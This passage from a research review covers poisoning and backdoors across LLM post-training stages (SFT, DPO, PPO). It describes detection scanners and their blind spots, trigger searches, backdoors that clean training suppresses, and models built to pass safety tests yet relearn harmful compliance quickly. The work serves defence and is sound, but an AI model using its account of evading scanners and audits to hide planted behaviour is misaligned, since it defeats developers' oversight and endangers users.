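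Comparing the final model with the pretrained model has another weakness when the planted behaviour is harmful compliance. The pretrained model has not yet learned to refuse reliably, so the most noticeable difference is that the final model refuses, and the backdoor is a small exception to that change. A planted preference for Larkfield mustard would be easier to spot because it would be new in both comparisons.

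How much each stage changes the weights also affects what inspection can reveal. *The Geometry of Learning* (2026) measures both the total change from the pretrained model and the change from DPO alone. It excludes two DPO models from its averages because one showed almost no change in the weights studied and the other matched its SFT version to four decimal places. Any poison in a step that small would be hard to see in the total change, which comes mostly from SFT. Comparing the models just before and after DPO at least excludes the SFT change.

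Some of the difference between checkpoints is also due to chance, because repeating a stage with another random seed gives slightly different weights. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) counts a difference as real only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs. A developer can apply the same rule to each stage with a few extra runs.

Doing both kinds of comparison takes little extra work once the checkpoints exist, and each can reveal changes that the other misses. Both require a pretrained model that the developer trusts, because poison in the pretraining data would affect both models in every comparison. A company that downloads only a finished assistant can usually compare it with the pretrained model, but cannot tell which stage caused a change.

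### Microsoft's scanner

Scanners that examine one model alone avoid the reference problem. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe one from Microsoft that needs only the model's files. It relies on a backdoored model's tendency to memorise its poisoned examples and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The model often reproduces training examples, including poisoned ones with the trigger.
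2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the piece, the model's answer becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

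The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that added security flaws to code, on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true rate could be as high as about 20%. When it failed, the trigger was either missing from the recurring pieces of text or not among the ten best candidates.

The scanner can detect a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact phrase. Later training on clean data may accidentally have the same effect, as it did in the German-language experiment by Souly and colleagues.

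An independent result casts some doubt on the extraction step. Petrowitsch and colleagues sampled 2,000 outputs from each of their backdoored models and ranked words by how much more often they appeared there than in the base model's outputs. No trigger word ranked higher than 2,950th. They used a simplified version of the step, not the full scanner, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. There are two other reasons to doubt that it would catch a sequential attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the backdoor came from SFT, and DPO may not make a model memorise swapped pairs in the same way. The questions used to test for fixed responses are also simple and harmless, so a trigger that only makes the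 model comply with harmful requests would probably not change the answers unless the defender added suitable questions and a way to score the answers.

### Searching for a trigger by trying words

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested what defenders can do when they have the weights and know which behaviour concerns them, but lack the training data and a clean reference. They released about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models were trained to comply with harmful requests, call dangerous prompts safe, answer negatively in general or answer negatively about one person.

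The simplest method was the best at recovering triggers. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens to around 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Methods that use gradients to search for an effective phrase never recovered the trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are phrases that make many models misbehave.

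These figures are optimistic because the researchers always put the real trigger among the candidates. Qwen models have about 150,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a given token only about 16% of the time. Testing all the tokens one at a time is feasible, but even the smaller sample gives 576 million two-token combinations. Sanderson and colleagues used a whole sentence as their trigger, "I need an honest answer, no games." A search through single tokens would find it only if one of its words activated the backdoor on its own.

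A high score does not prove that somebody planted a trigger either. On one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token already produced harmful answers to 53% of requests. Hughes and colleagues therefore added a second test. Let B measure how strongly the model's activations point towards refusal. They calculated how much a change in the input x alters the effect of the weights θ on B, which is the second derivative

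M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

and took its largest singular value. A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so this value should fall when the trigger is present. Keeping only candidates that reduced it to 80% or less of its normal level removed most jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers.

A search like this can't find backdoors activated by a topic, since no inserted word triggers them. Most of the models also had a 10% poison rate. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, but they note that a model is suspicious if almost any odd word can jailbreak it.

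### When to scan

The best time to look for an SFT backdoor is straight after SFT, while the trigger still works. Once clean DPO has suppressed the backdoor, as in the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, a behavioural scan would miss it even if the scan included the exact trigger sentence, because the model would no longer give a harmful answer.

Passing such an inspection is weak evidence of how the model will respond to more training. The backdoor stayed suppressed in the three-stage pipeline, but in *DANGERLENS*, the models with a harmful history tended to relearn the behaviour faster.

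Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, deliberately built a more extreme case. They trained three small models to refuse like their safe originals but to comply when someone added a small, fixed change to their activations at one layer. Tests with harmful requests and jailbreaks showed no consistent difference from the originals, and neither did a probe that read the models' activations. When trained further on harmful examples, however, the altered models became highly compliant within five steps, while the originals took 10 to 25.

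Jiang and colleagues needed full control of the training to do this, and they do not claim that ordinary training produces such models. Their result still shows why a developer should not declare a checkpoint safe midway through the pipeline based on its answers alone. Comparing its weights with those of the pretrained model, or running the re-exposure test on a disposable copy, may reveal a backdoor that its answers do not.

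The final model needs its own scan because poisoned data in a later stage can create a backdoor, strengthen an existing one or preserve it. A scan of the SFT model can't detect poison in the preference data, which is used only afterwards. Defences aimed at one stage also tend not to work on attacks from another. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found this by pairing attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning.

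The developer should also retest candidate triggers from earlier scans on the final model. A phrase that looked only slightly odd after SFT may have a much stronger effect after DPO, and retesting a short list takes far less compute than searching the vocabulary again. If a trigger worked after SFT but no longer works on the final model, the developer still has a reason to find the poisoned examples, because the backdoor could return if someone else fine-tunes the released model.

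## What would an audit of the whole pipeline look like, and how should it be tested?

Each defence in the previous sections examines one part of the pipeline, either the data, a training run or a model. Sanderson and colleagues call for end-to-end audits instead, but nobody seems to have built or tested one. As of December 2026, no published study appears to test a defence against an attack deliberately spread over two or more post-training stages. The closest is the test of Locphylax on Rando and Tramèr's finished models, whose SFT and preference data may both have been poisoned.

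### The nearest experiments

*Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade et al., 2025) tested the same data filters against two attacks, one that poisoned SFT data and one that poisoned the rewards and some of the prompts in a GRPO run. Both attacks trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to answer concisely while making it more positive about the United Kingdom or turkeys. The filters worked better against the GRPO attack, and their results varied with the target. A filter's detection rate at one stage therefore does not reliably predict its rate at the next. The study did not combine both kinds of poison in one pipeline.

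In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues tested defences against attacks from other phases of fine-tuning, on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Three methods for hardening a model in advance did almost nothing against a backdoor that an attacker later planted in the layer that converts words into numbers, and the attack success rate was at least 98% in all nine tests.

A repair applied between two stages could make the model worse before the next stage begins. Antidote, a method for deleting weights linked to harmful behaviour, cut the attack success rate (ASR) of one backdoor from 84% to 44% on an instruction-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters. On the base version of that model, the ASR rose from 64% to 98%, and compliance without the trigger rose from 4% to 88%.

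Each of these tests set one attack against one defence. Li and colleagues suggest that defences from different phases, such as Vaccine and Lisa, can complement each other, but the experiment they cite tested Lisa without Vaccine.

Broad coverage is rare in the older literature too. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that fewer than 1% of the defences covered every stage of training, meaning before, during and after a single training run. Researchers had tested over 73% of them on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of small images.

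Newer defences for language models have a similarly narrow focus. *P2P* (2025) adds harmless backdoors to one suspect dataset, and *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) deals with instruction tuning alone. In *Data to Defense*, Liu, Liang and colleagues describe a framework that spans the fine-tuning lifecycle, but they designed it for harmful examples in the data a customer uses to adapt a model.

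### A cross-stage audit in four steps

The audit described here combines defences that researchers have tested only separately, so nobody knows how much poison it would catch. Its main principle is that each check passes its evidence to the next, including evidence too weak to raise an alarm.

Auditing the whole pipeline has a precedent in privacy research. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out separate audits of pretraining and later adaptation, a joint audit of both, and an audit of how adaptation changes the exposure of the pretraining data. The last kind of audit is also relevant to poisoning, because a later training stage can suppress or preserve the effects of poisoned data from an earlier one.

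Before each stage, the developer records where the data came from and checks whether it shares ancestors with any dataset already in the pipeline. The developer then filters the examples and saves the scores of unusual phrases, even those below the alarm threshold. In the cooking example, the SFT filter might give "for a rainy evening" a z-score of 2.2 and let it through. When the preference data arrives, the developer looks for the phrase again, especially in pairs from Hearth Recipes, which supplied both datasets.

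After each stage, the developer saves the checkpoint, compares it with the previous one and with the pretrained model, and tests the saved phrases as triggers. If "for a rainy evening" makes the model recommend Larkfield mustard, the developer has found the backdoor before preference training can hide it. A phrase with only a slight effect stays on the list for the next stage. If someone else ran the training, the developer also needs evidence that they used the declared data. The partial replay by Seddik and colleagues is one option for getting it.

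At the end of the pipeline, the developer tries every saved phrase alone and in pairs. Ten phrases make only 45 pairs, so the test is still short. A general detector would help with triggers that are not among the saved phrases. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) investigates whether backdoors with different triggers and behaviours share an internal mechanism, which such a detector could look for.

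The developer should run the final tests both with and without the instructions and examples that the deployed assistant will have in its prompt. He and colleagues cite evidence that examples in the prompt can weaken a backdoor from instruction tuning. An assistant that is safe only with those examples would be unsafe to release as downloadable weights.

After finding poison, the developer uses the lineage records to remove it from every stage, then retrains from a checkpoint that predates it. The rebuilt pipeline needs the same audit. The developer must also check other models that share an early stage. For example, Olmo 3, a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, has one version that reasons at length and one that answers directly. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), both build on the same SFT stage for reasoning, so poison in that stage would reach both.

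The table shows which steps each of the three defenders can perform.

| Step | Evidence passed on | Developer | Company that downloads an assistant | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before each stage | shared sources, scores of unusual phrases | every stage | only stages it adds | only with access to the data |
| After each stage | checkpoint, weight changes, candidate triggers | every stage | only stages it adds | only with access to saved checkpoints |
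| End of pipeline | triggers that work, triggers that stopped working | yes | yes, but without candidates from earlier stages | yes, but possibly only by sending prompts |
| After a discovery | affected datasets and checkpoints | can trace and retrain | can retrain its own stages | can trace if records exist, but cannot retrain |

An audit also does not protect users if someone replaces the model afterwards. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, is about attackers who give an AI system a hidden loyalty. It recommends that companies keep tamper-proof records of all training data, audit the trained model and prevent anyone from swapping it for another. Its author suspected in January 2026 that frontier companies did not yet reliably prevent swapping. Comparing hashes of the audited and deployed weights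 would reveal a swap, but not a change to the instructions in the prompt.

### The number of runs

Suppose a researcher wants to test four poison levels (none, low, medium and high) in each of three stages, SFT, DPO and PPO. Testing every combination takes

4 × 4 × 4 = 64

pipeline runs. Varying one stage at a time takes only

1 + 3 × 3 = 10

runs, which are one clean pipeline and three for each stage. But these ten leave out all 54 combinations with poison in two or three stages. In the two-stage PPO experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, varying one stage at a time would have found an ASR near zero in every run.

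The 64 pipelines can share their early stages. The researcher trains four SFT models, continues each with four versions of the DPO data, and continues each of the resulting 16 models with four versions of the PPO data. This takes 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 stage runs instead of 192, not counting the reward models. However, the 16 pipelines built on each SFT model all share its chance peculiarities. Running everything with three random seeds would show how much these peculiarities matter, but would bring the total to 252 stage runs.

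A researcher can start with a smaller test that uses two levels per stage, clean and poisoned, and takes eight pipelines (14 stage runs). They can then add levels where the stages seem to interact. Running only four of the eight pipelines, a common shortcut in experimental design, would be a mistake because the results could not separate the effect of poisoning one stage from the interaction between the other two, which the test is supposed to find.

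Giving every stage its own trigger means repeating the 54 combined attacks, because whether stages share a trigger matters only when at least two of them contain poison.

### False alarms and shared blind spots

A check with a 5% false-alarm rate seems accurate, but an audit uses several. If three such checks are independent, the chance that at least one of them flags a clean pipeline is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

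An audit with a check before and after each of three stages, and another at the end, has seven checks. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, the overall false-alarm rate is about 30%. To keep the overall rate at 5% with three checks, each must have a false-alarm rate of about 1.7%, which usually means missing more poison.

Most alarms would be false if poisoning is rare. Suppose that one pipeline in 100 is poisoned, and that the three checks together catch 90% of poisoned pipelines but also flag about 14% of clean ones. Only about 6% of flagged pipelines would then be poisoned. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer inspection rather than automatic rejection.

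The calculation for missed attacks is less reliable, because checks can share a weakness. If each of three checks misses 30% of attacks and the misses are independent, all three miss only 0.3³, or 2.7%. But suppose that 20% of attacks are invisible to every check, and that each check misses 12.5% of the rest. Each one still misses 30% overall, yet the chance that all three miss an attack is now

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20%

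Different checks in a pipeline are likely to miss some of the same attacks. Two filters may rely on the same trusted reward model, and two comparisons may start from the same poisoned checkpoint. An attacker who knows the thresholds can also keep the evidence just below each one. Researchers therefore have to run the whole audit on the same poisoned pipelines and count how often every check fails, rather than multiply miss rates from separate papers.

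### What a fair test should include

The test should cover one attacker who uses the same trigger at every stage, several attackers with different triggers and aims, and several attackers who agree on a trigger. It should also include single-stage attacks, because combining evidence across stages can dilute a signal that appears in only one.

The test models must be large enough for the attack to work. Qwen3 1.7B resisted the combined attack on SFT and PPO, so any defence would appear to work on it. The 4-billion-parameter version was vulnerable, so it is a sensible minimum for that pipeline. Tests should also include more than one kind of model. In the survey by Li and colleagues, extra training on 50 refusals cut one backdoor's attack success rate from 56% to 6% on an instruction-tuned Qwen model, but raised it slightly on the other four models.

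Clean controls should contain the trigger phrase with normal answers and correct labels, as those used by Petrowitsch and colleagues did. Estimating a low false-alarm rate also takes many controls. Even if the audit raises no alarm on 59 independently trained clean pipelines, a researcher can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 5%.

Attackers should know how the audit works, which Abad and colleagues found that tests of defences almost never allow. The Forethought note proposes a contest for this purpose. The defending team fixes its methods, and the attacking team tries to get poison past them. If it fails, it gains new powers one at a time:

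1. It can insert large amounts of poison at any point in training.
2. It can make repeated attempts against the fixed defence.
3. It can examine the model's internals midway through training.

Once an attack succeeds, the attackers keep it fixed while the defenders improve their methods. For a cross-stage audit, the attackers should see the thresholds at every stage and be free to divide their poison across the stages accordingly. The final score should come from attacks the defenders have never seen, since they could otherwise tune the audit to known ones.

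Tests should also measure how much usefulness the model loses. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, Vaccine reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 9.5%, but accuracy on the ordinary task fell from 32.3% to 12.6%. If an audit filters data, tests should count the good examples it discards and measure the effect of discarding them at several stages in a row. The results should also report how much computation the audit needs, because a developer has to run it for every new model.

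### Can researchers afford these tests?

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) doubt that research of this kind can make measurable progress on large language models. An attack on an image classifier has a clear goal, such as making it label a stop sign as something else. A poisoned language model may spread misinformation or give harmful advice, and researchers have no exact definition of either. Researchers often use another model to judge a model's answers, but a defence that resembles the judge can score well without being effective.

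Multiple training stages add to the difficulty because each may allow different attacks and a later one may overwrite earlier poison. A rigorous experiment also needs a clean model trained from scratch for comparison, and a single training run can cost millions of dollars. Rando and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the field looks less successful because it has moved from toy problems to real ones, but they still advise choosing narrow, formally defined problems for scientific work.

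Sequential poisoning can be made into such a problem. Sanderson and colleagues fixed the trigger, the planted behaviour and the poison rates, and needed one H100 chip for each SFT run and two for each DPO or PPO run. If every stage took a day, the 84 stage runs would use about 3,900 chip-hours, or roughly $8,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A university group could afford this, but the results might not hold for a commercial model with far more data and parameters.

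Fully open pipelines can narrow that gap. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a training cost of $2.75 million at $2 per H100-hour. Post-training took about nine days, during which the developers ran each stage several times to find good settings. A researcher could start from the published base model and avoid the cost of pretraining. Running 64 pipelines one after another at nine days each would still take 576 days, but reusing the published settings should shorten each run considerably.

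Two studies of training-data detection have already retrained open models. *WildTrace* (2026) reran SFT, DPO and GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, but it started DPO and GRPO from the Allen Institute's published checkpoints rather than its own, so poison in the new SFT run would never reach the later stages.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) has a better design for this purpose. It took an altered version of OLMo 2 1B and a control through SFT, DPO and two rounds of reinforcement learning, with each stage continuing from the one before. A poisoning test could use the same design but would need a larger model.

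Open pipelines still leave several things untested. Olmo 3 follows DPO with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so testing poison in a PPO reward model would require adding a stage. Its published datasets also aren't guaranteed to be clean. Its developers used about 4.9 million GPU-hours to generate data for SFT and DPO and select prompts for reinforcement learning. A researcher can easily add poisoned examples to that data, but studying a poisoned generator would require regenerating much of it. A company with private suppliers and a much larger model would have to repeat at least the most important tests itself.

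### Several attackers with different aims

Experiments can cover only some of the ways in which attackers might interact, and there is little theory to fill the gaps. Earlier mathematical work on poisoning usually describes two players, an attacker and a defender, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Sanderson and colleagues describe something more complicated. If T₁ and T₂ are the training procedures of two stages, and D₁ and D₂ their data, then

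θ₁ = T₁(θ₀, D₁)

θ₂ = T₂(θ₁, D₂)

where θ₀ is the pretrained model. One attacker changes D₁ and another changes D₂, but both care about the final model θ₂. Their aims may agree, conflict or have nothing to do with each other.

One of two starting points that Sanderson and colleagues suggest is the Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a plan and a follower responds to it. In their threat model, the SFT attacker acts first, but the preference attacker cannot see what the SFT attacker did and so cannot respond to it. The developer is a more natural leader, because attackers may learn the audit procedure and choose their poison in response.

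A small example with invented numbers shows why the number of attackers matters. A developer has time to check only one of two datasets, and a check always finds the poison. Undetected SFT poison does 1 unit of harm and undetected preference poison does 3. If the developer checks the SFT data with probability p, the expected harm is

1 − p from SFT poison

3p from preference poison

A single attacker who can poison only one dataset will choose whichever does more harm. The developer's best plan is to check the SFT data a quarter of the time, which makes the harm from either choice equal and limits it to 0.75. If separate attackers poison both datasets, the total harm is 1 + 2p, where p is the probability of checking the SFT data, so the developer should always check the preference data.

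The other starting point is algorithmic collective action, the study of groups that coordinate changes to their data to steer a learning algorithm. Recent work covers two or more groups that all change one shared dataset at the same time. Its results do not carry over directly to a pipeline, where the second attacker poisons the training of a model that the first attacker has already altered.

The example also assumes that the harms are additive, which was not true of the attacks Sanderson and colleagues tested. A theory would have to predict how a given pair of attacks interacts before a developer could use it to divide an audit between stages.
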